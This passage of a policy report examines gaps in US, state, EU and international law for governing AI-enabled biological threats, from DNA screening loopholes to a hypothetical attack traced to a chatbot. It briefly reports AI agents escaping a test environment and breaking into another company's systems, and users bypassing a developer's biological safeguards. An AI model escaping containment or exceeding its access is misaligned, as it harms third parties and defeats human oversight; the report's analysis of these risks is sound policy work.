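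The third doubt concerns NIST. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change real progress, but says NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money. NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Either problem could delay the whole system, because a supplier cannot use a verified screening service until NIST has verified one.

Screening is still useful despite these weaknesses, because an attacker who has to assemble dozens of fragments or find an old machine needs more skill and time, and might make a mistake that someone notices. But AI models could supply some of that skill, so the benefit may shrink as the models improve.

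### One order, two buyers

In a hypothetical case, the policy is in full force and a design tool has proposed a modified viral gene of 1,500 nucleotides. The sequence resembles part of a known dangerous pathogen.

The first buyer is a university laboratory with a federal grant. It must choose a certified supplier, which verifies the laboratory's identity and sends the sequence to a screening service. The service flags the order and reports it to the federal authorities. If the supplier is satisfied that the laboratory has a legitimate purpose, it can fill the order, and it keeps the record for at least eight years. If the researcher had used an uncertified supplier, the university could have lost its funding. The experiment may also need review under the July policy.

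The second buyer is a start-up with private investors and no federal money. It sends the same file to a supplier that sells only to private customers and does no screening. Neither company has broken the policy, and no one has to tell the FBI. The start-up could have chosen a certified supplier, which might well have checked the order, but according to NTI the policy does not require suppliers to screen their private customers.

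The select agent rules and the biological weapons laws still apply to the start-up. But it does not have to register a single gene from an unlisted virus, and without a screening report, investigators may have no reason to ask what the gene is for.

An attacker with a credit card is in the same position as the second buyer. Esvelt hopes the policy will lead companies to screen everyone, and its text encourages them to do so. A large supplier might find it simpler to use one procedure for all customers. But suppliers with no federally funded customers have little reason to pay for screening, and they can undercut the companies that do.

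### Private laboratories and AI companies

The July policy has a similar gap, although it affects some privately funded research. A university that accepts federal life sciences funding must check all of its life sciences research, whoever paid for it, and report any actual or potential dangerous gain-of-function work to its main federal funder each year. But the policy doesn't forbid such work when it is privately funded. According to a footnote, "additional statutory action is required" to stop it everywhere.

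| Who is doing the work | July 2026 research policy | November 2026 screening policy |
|---|---|---|
| A university laboratory using a federal grant | Applies in full | Applies |
| A privately funded project at the same university | The university must check it and report dangerous work | Probably applies, because the university receives federal money |
| A company laboratory with no federal money | Encouraged to follow it | Does not apply |
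| An AI company that works only on computers, with no federal money | Does not apply | Does not apply, since it buys no DNA |

The third row includes an AI company that opens its own laboratory to test its models' designs. Under the July policy, organisations without federal funding may lose eligibility for later funding and contracts if they do not adopt similar oversight. A company that hopes to sell its model to the government might take that risk seriously. But the oversight concerns its laboratory, and adopting it would not oblige the company to test the model or restrict access to it.

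The White House needs a statute to bind a DNA company that accepts no federal money, so stronger wording in the policies would not have closed the gap. Section 262a may provide enough authority to require screening, but neither policy uses it to regulate private buyers. A later president could also rewrite both policies without Congress's approval.

### Two bills to cover the whole market

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the first bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3741* (2026), on 29 January, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill, titled the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA, or equipment to make it, to people in the United States. The source of the buyer's money would no longer matter, so the start-up's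 supplier would have to check both the order and the customer.

The bill also addresses split orders, in which pieces of the same sequence are ordered from different companies. Suppliers could report suspicious orders to a shared system that could detect this without exposing customers' private data. Auditors would send test orders at random intervals. The Attorney General could sue individual violators for up to $500,000 and organisations for up to $750,000, and a court could order them to stop.

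To limit the burden, Commerce would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks and let suppliers offer faster reviews to established institutions. It would have to update the rules at least every two years. NIST would develop ways to decide whether a new sequence is dangerous, which the government will need if AI tools produce designs unlike any listed sequence. The bill calls screening a "stopgap" while the government develops a broader biosecurity strategy. It imposes no duties on the developers of AI tools.

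S. 3741's definition of a supplier depends on sales to people in the United States, so an American company that sold only to foreign customers would seem to fall outside it. NTI wants the law to cover those sales too. It recommends combining S. 3741 with H.R. 10197, a bipartisan House bill on the security of DNA synthesis in domestic and foreign trade. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026) shows that the bill was introduced on 31 August and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

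Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of it, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have an obvious interest in a law that places duties on another industry. The DNA companies' signatures are better evidence that the plan is workable, because those companies would have to carry out the duties. They would also benefit, since the law would bind competitors that now save money by skipping the checks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own rules for its own benefit.

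Congress has made more progress with a weaker measure. The House has passed H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. The bill supports voluntary standards, and the committee's summary says it would strengthen biosecurity "without regulation". The version on Congress.wiki would authorise $5 million a year for part of NIST's work, but from funds already authorised for the institute.

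In November NTI was still urging Congress to pass a law that covers every supplier. S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI hopes for a combined law early in the next Congress. If one passed in the spring of 2027 and gave Commerce a year to write the rules, the start-up's supplier could keep filling orders without checking them until 2028.

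## Do state, European or international rules fill the gap?

State and European rules fill part of the gap. California requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess biological risk, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027, but neither state's AI law lets officials stop a release. The European Commission can make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, though only within the European Union. The state and European laws don't cover most biological design tools. International agreements on disease and biological weapons bind governments, not companies.

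### Which developers the state laws cover

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's equivalent is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

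Both laws apply to "frontier models", which learn from broad data, produce general output and take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still report serious incidents, but the civil penalties in both laws apply only to large developers.

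A typical biological design tool falls outside both state laws because it is trained on narrow data and uses far less computing power than their thresholds require. The states did not adopt the much lower threshold that President Biden's 2023 reporting order set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. New York also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

### What counts as a catastrophic biological risk

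The two states define catastrophic risk identically, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. Their definition includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will give "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a biological weapon. The model must also be likely to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

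This definition doesn't cover all biological uplift, because a model might make an attack possible by correcting a novice's basic mistakes, without giving expert-level help. The definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. A developer could invoke this exclusion by arguing that every fact in its chatbot's answers appears in some journal. The state could reply that the exclusion covers information, not the work of turning it into a plan for one person's equipment and skills. In the 2025 bench trial, many novices lacked a workable plan even though they could consult the whole internet.

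### What developers must disclose, and how fast

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does about them and how it uses outside testers. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It may leave out details that would endanger public safety. New York's RAISE Act, as set out in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, has almost the same requirements.

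Large developers must give the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. New York's go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Both offices can pass incident reports to other agencies, including federal ones.

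California requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. In both states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The weakness is that the definition of an incident generally covers biological misuse only after somebody has been harmed. Stolen model weights count only if the theft leads to death or injury. When people got round Anthropic's biological safeguards in 2026, it would not have qualified because nobody was hurt. The 24-hour rule uses the same definition, so a developer that discovered a customer growing a pathogen might have no duty under either law to report it before anyone fell ill.

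This problem has already arisen in California with hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the episode, according to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual summary of incidents by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), but it may have few to include because the definition is so narrow.

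### What a state can do about a dangerous model

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model that gives novices substantial help with a pathogen, releasing such a model violates the law, and California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as "large".

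The company could also weaken the framework before the release. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so the public might learn of the new policy only after the weights were online. If the framework had always allowed the release, there would be no violation. No California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

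The attorney general might sue under California's general unfair competition law, which lets judges forbid unlawful business practices. At most, a suit would probably hold the company to its own promises.

New York came closer to controlling model releases. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), but the final law does not. It does bar large developers from operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, which must list the company's owners and contacts and anything else the new office requires. The office could perhaps ask for biological test results, but the law does not expressly authorize it to reject a statement because the results are alarming. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

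Illinois passed a third law in July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later. An audit should catch a company that ignores its framework, but a weak framework could still pass.

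Supporters of this approach think detailed rules would soon be out of date. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes so quickly. This is a fair argument against a fixed list of safeguards, but it is less persuasive against a power to stop a release in an emergency, because that power need not specify any technology in advance.

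California may go further. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to draw up safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published in November, include state safety standards, mandatory independent testing and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to enact them, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed them up. A bill passed in 2027 would therefore normally take effect in 2028.

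### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can override, or preempt, state law, but as of early December 2026 it has not done so for these laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which opposes state regulation of AI and created a Justice Department task force to challenge such regulation in court. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* points out that the order "does not preempt state law" by itself. The privacy group EPIC goes further, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

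EPIC's claim is slightly too broad, because a valid federal regulation can override state law. But the agency issuing it would need authority from Congress, and no agency has that authority over AI models in general. The task force could instead argue that the state laws burden interstate commerce or compel speech. A heavy burden on commerce is harder to show because developers already publish much of this information voluntarily, but the speech argument is less settled.

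California and New York prepared for a federal law. Both can let developers satisfy their incident rules by meeting an equivalent federal standard, and California's SB 53 yields wherever federal law preempts it. In June 2026 a House Democrat and a House Republican proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the draft as turning the states' approach into a single federal framework. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to survive November's elections, though the new Congress could adopt a federal standard.

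### A governor's emergency powers

Governors have broader emergency powers than the Secretary of Health and Human Services. After the anthrax letters of 2001, scholars at Georgetown and Johns Hopkins drafted the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act, and many states adopted parts of it. Under the model act, a governor can declare an emergency before anyone is ill if there is an "imminent threat" of an illness believed to come from bioterrorism.

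Health officials can then close a building or destroy material that may endanger public health. They can also take over private supplies and buildings needed for the response, and the state must pay for what it takes. Doctors, laboratories and pharmacists must report unusual illnesses or prescriptions, but software companies have no equivalent duty.

The act pairs destruction with decontamination and was plainly written for contaminated objects. A governor's lawyer could argue that model weights are dangerous "material", or that a data centre is a dangerous building, but neither reading is natural. State judges have also become less deferential since COVID-19. In 2020 Michigan's Supreme Court struck down the emergency statute behind many of the governor's pandemic orders because it gave her too much of the legislature's power.

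California matters most because several leading developers have their headquarters there. The *California Emergency Services Act* (1970) covers "natural, manmade, or war-caused emergencies" that put life in extreme peril. Once the governor proclaims a state of emergency, he may use all of the state's police power (its general authority to protect health and safety) in the affected area and commandeer private property if the state pays its reasonable value. During an attack that investigators had traced to a particular chatbot, he could try to order its developer to suspend it. A court might well uphold a short, narrow order. The legal case for an order would be much weaker before an attack. The November proposal for an express shutdown power suggests that officials do not want to rely on the existing law.

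If the emergency is in Ohio and the developer is in San Francisco, Ohio's officials cannot enter the company's offices and may need a California court's help to get its records. If Ohio's law allowed it, the governor could order the company to stop serving people in Ohio, because a state may regulate what companies sell there. An order to shut the model down nationwide would invite a challenge under the Constitution's commerce clause. But an order limited to Ohio would do little to stop an attacker, who could drive to Indiana or disguise a computer's location.

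### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It imposes extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning that the models' capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The Commission can also designate other general-purpose models as posing this risk.

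The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's introductory text mentions biological risks, including ways a model might lower "barriers to entry" for weapons development, which is close to a description of biological uplift. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading American developers have signed, makes biological weapons one of four risks that signatories must always assess.

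Under the Act, a single death or serious injury can count as a serious incident, so the threshold is far below 50 victims. But the Act still requires harm, so a near miss may go unreported.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to give it access. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require safeguards. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

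No American agency has a comparable set of powers, but the Commission's have limits. It does not license models, so a developer can release one without waiting for approval. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers are already disputing how far the Act reaches in the case of the AI agents that broke into other companies' systems during tests. A developer could also dispute the Act's reach if the Commission tried to block an open-weight model before its release. Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI, said at the launch of the institute's commentary on the Act that many of the Act's most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

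The agent cases also show how slowly the Commission may move. By mid-October it was reportedly questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing their replies, and that formal investigations could open that month. By contrast, the US Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic led to two models going offline within hours. The Commission's procedure gives a company more chance to answer, but the delay becomes a problem when a release is a week away.

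Withdrawing a model from the European market would still leave Americans with access to it, unless the developer chose to withdraw it everywhere. Most biological design tools also fall outside these duties because they are not general-purpose models.

The AI Act does not compensate victims, but a separate EU directive on product liability helps them more. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and keeps the manufacturer liable for a defect even if someone else's act also contributed to the harm. This would weaken the argument that the attacker alone is responsible, though the victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside a business.

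### Agreements that bind governments

The European Union also has a health emergency law, Regulation 2022/2371 on serious cross-border threats to health. It covers biological threats of any origin, including deliberate ones. Member states must prepare response plans and alert one another quickly through a shared system. The Commission can recognise a public health emergency for the whole Union, which helps it monitor shortages and buy medicines jointly. These measures would help after an AI-enabled attack, but they give the Commission no power over the AI's developer.

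The International Health Regulations work similarly on a global scale. Governments must be able to detect outbreaks and must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event that could become an international emergency. The regulations are an agreement between states, so a company has no duty to notify anyone unless its government passes a law requiring it. The United States left the organisation in January 2026, and it is doubtful whether the regulations still bind the country.

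The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires its members to prevent anyone on their territory from developing or holding the weapons it bans. It also applies to companies only through national law, which in the United States means the criminal laws against biological weapons. A government could cite the Convention as a reason to regulate AI models, but it has no inspectors and no body that could give orders to a developer.

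### The five tasks compared

| Rule | Obtain information | Test models | Require safeguards | Stop a release | Respond and compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes, from the largest developers | Developers report on their own tests | Only those the developer has promised | No | No |
| State emergency health powers | Mainly from the health system | No | Doubtful | Doubtful, and only within the state | Yes, with payment for property the state takes |
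| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, by the developer and the Commission | Yes | Yes, within the EU, but uncertain before a model reaches the market | Incident reports and corrective measures, but no compensation |
| EU health threats regulation | From member states | No | No | No | Coordinates the response |
| International Health Regulations | From governments | No | No | No | Coordinates the response |
| Biological Weapons Convention | From governments | No | Only through national law | Only through national law | Members may assist a country under attack |

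Some of these rules could still affect people outside their territory. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to apply the strictest common standard to all their customers, as companies did with European privacy law. This could extend European testing and safeguards to American users without action by Congress. A European order to withdraw a model is least likely to have this effect, because a developer that loses its European sales has a strong incentive to keep its American ones.

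## Which agency could act at each stage of an incident?

Before anyone falls ill, no federal agency has clear authority to make an American developer test a model, fix it or keep it from American users. Officials can ask, and in 2026 the leading companies have usually agreed. Once people fall ill, the FBI and the health agencies have strong powers over patients, suspects and evidence, but no agency can recall a model whose weights are already public.

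In a hypothetical case that illustrates these limits, a large company in San Francisco has trained a general-purpose model. The company has a testing agreement with CAISI and has signed the White House's voluntary safety accord, so officials have more access to it than to most developers. The person who will misuse the model is an American living in Ohio and acting alone.

### Tests show uplift before release

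A month before release, the company's staff find that the model gives novices substantial help with a known pathogen. No federal law requires them to tell anyone. Under California's SB 53, the company can wait until release day to publish its risk summary, and its confidential reports to the state cover only internal use of its models.

CAISI might well find out sooner. It is part of NIST and serves as the AI industry's main contact for government testing. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have had similar agreements since 2024, and the government has renegotiated both, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

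Under these agreements, CAISI tests models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a user who bypassed the safeguards would see. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which suits biology because some of the questions may be too dangerous to publish. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

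All of this requires the company's consent. NIST describes the resulting changes as "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI's testers confirmed the worrying result, they could tell the company and warn other agencies, but no statute lets CAISI demand access to a model, set a pass mark or delay a launch.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives officials another way to see a model early, although it was designed to address hacking. It directs several departments to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

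Biological capability is not part of that definition. A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify, and neither would a biological design tool. The company's model would probably qualify anyway, because leading general-purpose models tend to be good at both, but the order doesn't direct officials to look for biological uplift. The order also bars using its section on new models to create any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

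The detailed framework under the order might go further than the order, but the public can't check. The administration reportedly finished it in early August and declined to release it. ARI (2026), an AI policy group, joined a coalition letter of 9 September asking the president to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

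The Commerce Department would have the most plausible power to delay the launch. It could send the company an "is-informed" letter requiring a licence before it serves foreigners, though lawyers dispute whether using a chatbot is an export. The letter would not stop the company from serving the man in Ohio. Commerce could also demand the test results under the Defense Production Act, if Congress keeps the Act in force, but that would not stop the launch.

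A government request might be enough to limit a model's release. On 26 June, two weeks after Commerce's export letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a wider launch in early July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute where Conner works. The Center calls the review framework "voluntary" in name only. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* for the libertarian Cato Institute, largely agrees. He thinks the arrangement may be worse than formal licensing because companies have no public standard to meet, no published reasons and no way to appeal.

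Two institutes that disagree about most regulation have described the same pressure, but their evidence is one export letter and one delayed launch, both prompted by hacking. The company in this case would probably agree to wait. If a company refused, the government would have to defend its legal position in court and could lose. A university laboratory about to publish a design tool might never receive a request to wait.

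### The model goes on sale

The company adds safeguards and launches the model on its own computers. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it signed on 29 September 2026, now becomes relevant. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, including biological risks, during training and after release;
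- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord set no dates, but on 3 December 2026 its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

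The AI labs are to hire auditors by December, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that they have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor that found weak biological safeguards would report to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes a report to the government.

President Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that he announced the task force the following week. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which can follow up on missed dates but has no power over companies beyond what its members' departments already hold. The accord also covers different companies from the testing agreements. Microsoft has a testing agreement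 with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies with testing agreements in May.

A public promise can still create some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that deceive consumers, so one that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned could face a case. The FTC can also order companies to answer written questions about their business. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, asking how they tested chatbots for harm to children. It could ask similar questions about biological safeguards, but a company might object that preventing bioterrorism is not consumer protection.

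California's attorney general could sue if the release broke the company's own safety framework. The European Commission could demand changes or a withdrawal within the European Union. Neither could stop the company from serving the man in Ohio just because the model was dangerous.

### Someone finds a flaw in the safeguards

Two months later, an outside researcher bypasses the model's biological safeguards and tells the company. Some developers pay for such discoveries. OpenAI's most recent competition offered up to $50,000 for a general way to defeat ChatGPT's biological safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service.

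Nobody has been hurt, so the state reporting rules don't apply and the company has no legal duty to report the discovery. Under the accord, the company should fix the problem, but it would face no penalty for being slow. CAISI could offer to test the fix.

The Commerce Department could send a company a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, but citing biological weapons, and require the company to fix the model before granting a licence. The man in Ohio would lose access only if the company, like Anthropic, couldn't tell foreigners from Americans and switched the model off for everyone.

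The government has much clearer powers over a customer who asks an AI model how to make people ill than over the model itself. If the company's monitoring staff noticed his questions, federal law would let the company give the authorities his conversations, provided it believed in good faith that somebody was in danger of death or serious injury. The FBI could then investigate him, ask a judge for a warrant, and arrest him if he had taken a substantial step towards making a weapon, all without any agency needing authority over AI.

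That is probably the best chance to prevent the attack, but it depends on someone noticing. In this case the company's software doesn't flag the conversations and nobody reads them.

### The weights become public

In the autumn the company replaces the model with a newer one and publishes the old model's weights. The man downloads a copy, and from then on the company can't see what he asks it.

The government would have had to act before publication, and its legal options were poor. The export rules generally exclude published software, and a judge would probably have refused an injunction under section 177 without evidence that the company knew of a planned attack. The company would also have invoked the First Amendment, though *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech.

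After publication, officials could ask American websites to remove the file, but other people, some of them abroad, would already have copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help with open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

If a thief had published the weights, the FBI could pursue the thief for computer crimes and theft of trade secrets. A court could order an American website to take the file down, but neither action would remove the copies others had already made.

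Publication makes testing easier, because CAISI can download the weights and test them without anyone's permission, as it did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. If the tests confirmed the danger, the government could prepare by authorising an unapproved vaccine for emergency use and using the PREP Act to protect its makers from liability.

DNA screening might still stop the man, but he has no federal funding and can choose a supplier that doesn't screen its private customers.

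### An illness of unknown origin

In March, three hospitals in Columbus admit patients with the same severe illness, and the usual tests don't identify it. Nobody suspects an attack or the involvement of a chatbot.

Ohio's health officials make the first decisions. According to FEMA, the federal disaster agency, state, local, tribal and territorial health agencies have primary authority over the public health response in their areas, including isolation, quarantine and limits on movement. Their rules may differ from CDC's guidance. CDC normally sends investigators at a state's invitation, and its laboratories can examine samples that local laboratories can't identify.

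By statute, the Secretary of Health and Human Services leads the federal public health and medical response. The Secretary could now declare an emergency under section 319 because there would be no doubt that a disease exists. CDC could also use section 361 for its traditional purpose of keeping infected people from travelling between states, though the president might first have to add the disease to the quarantine list.

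The main federal plan for such events is FEMA's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023). It replaced a 2017 version and covers biological incidents whatever their cause, according to the Pediatric Pandemic Network's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan*. The health department has its own response plan (HHS, 2024), which it updated in March 2026. Such plans divide work among agencies but give them no new legal powers. Agencies also don't have to wait for a formal emergency to begin work. Under an older *Biological Incident Annex*, they could investigate jointly, with or without a declaration by the president or the Secretary.

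The government also has systems to detect an attack before patients reach hospital. BioWatch, a Homeland Security programme, samples the air in large cities for certain known agents. According to FEMA, officials discuss a positive result locally, and then federal and local officials should hold a national conference call within two hours of the alert. The system would probably miss a virus it wasn't built to find. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* warns that public health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread.

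#### The FBI and CDC work together

If officials suspect a deliberate release, the FBI leads the criminal investigation. A 2003 presidential directive gives the Attorney General lead responsibility for investigating terrorism, and using a biological weapon is a federal crime. An earlier planning guide from SBCCOM, then the US Army's command for chemical and biological defence, also named the FBI as the lead federal agency for dealing with a terrorist threat.

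Health investigators continue their own work alongside the FBI, and both need many of the same facts. A CDC epidemiologist asks patients where they went and whom they met to find the source of the disease, while an FBI agent asks the same questions to find a suspect. The two may therefore interview a patient together, although some patients will say less with an agent in the room. The FBI and doctors may also want a sample handled differently, because the FBI has to preserve evidence for a trial and doctors want the fastest possible diagnosis.

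Investigators can take a long time to discover that an outbreak was deliberate. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, and 751 people fell ill. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among food handlers. They learned the real cause about a year later, after the commune's leader accused some of his followers. During a similar delay in Ohio, officials could treat patients and trace their contacts, but they would have no reason to ask an AI company for anything.

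#### Who coordinates the agencies?

Some agency has to notice when a health problem is also a security problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) points out that no federal body's main job is to detect and prevent biological threats. Dozens of agencies share the work, and each tends to look for the dangers that its existing tools can address. In this case, CAISI studies the model and CDC studies the disease, but neither is responsible for connecting the two.

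The White House could make the connection if it had enough staff. About 30 people worked on biosecurity there at the end of President Biden's term. The team shrank after President Trump returned to office, and at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity, according to a *Washington Post* investigation summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. The administration also closed the White House pandemic office, then reopened it in spring 2026 after an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Officials told the newspaper that they had been developing policy on AI and biological safety for more than a year.

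### Investigators link the illness to the model

In June, the FBI traces some laboratory supplies to the man in Ohio and searches his home under a warrant. His laptop contains the downloaded model and messages suggesting that he used the company's chatbot first. Agents want the company's logs, which might identify accomplices or show what he made.

A 1986 law, the Stored Communications Act, sets most of the rules for getting customer records from technology companies.

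| What the FBI wants | What it needs | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| To stop the company from deleting records for 90 days | A request, which it can renew for another 90 days | No |
| The customer's name, payment details and log-in times | A subpoena | Only by persuading a court to block it |
| The conversations themselves | A warrant from a judge, based on probable cause | Only by persuading a court to block it |
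| Records immediately, because lives are in danger | The company's agreement | Yes |

Congress wrote the Act with email and rented computer storage in mind, and how it applies to chatbots is less certain. Investigators can avoid most of that uncertainty by getting a warrant for the conversations, which shouldn't be difficult once they have a named suspect.

Without a suspect, the FBI would find it harder to get records. It might ask for the records of every customer who had asked about the pathogen, most of whom would be students, doctors and worried parents. Police have used similar warrants to find everyone who searched for a particular address online. In 2023 Colorado's Supreme Court let prosecutors use evidence from such a warrant in a fatal arson case because the police had acted in good faith, but it did not decide whether the warrant was valid.

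A warrant also gets investigators only the records the company has kept. No general federal law requires a developer to store its customers' conversations, and the man's questions to the chatbot may be more than a year old. His later questions were never on the company's computers, so the laptop is the only source for them.

#### Could officials order the company to do anything else?

The FBI can test the published weights itself, but it might need the original chatbot with its old safeguards to find out what the man saw, and the company may have to rebuild that version. In 2016 the government asked a judge to make Apple write software that would unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple objected, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so it is still unclear how much technical help a court could demand from an AI company.

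Officials may also worry about imitators if the company's newer model has the same weakness. The company would probably suspend that model as soon as officials called, if only to limit its liability. If it refused, California's governor would have a better chance of suspending the model under the state's emergency law than CDC would under section 361. Commerce could restrict only foreign use. None of these orders would affect copies people had already downloaded.

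The Justice Department could prosecute the man. It could prosecute the company only if somebody there knew what he was planning or wanted it to happen, and in this case nobody did.

His victims would have to sue the company under state tort law, and it would be hard to prove that the harm would not have happened without the model. State funds for crime victims can cover some medical bills and lost wages, but they are not designed for an epidemic.

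### Authority at each stage

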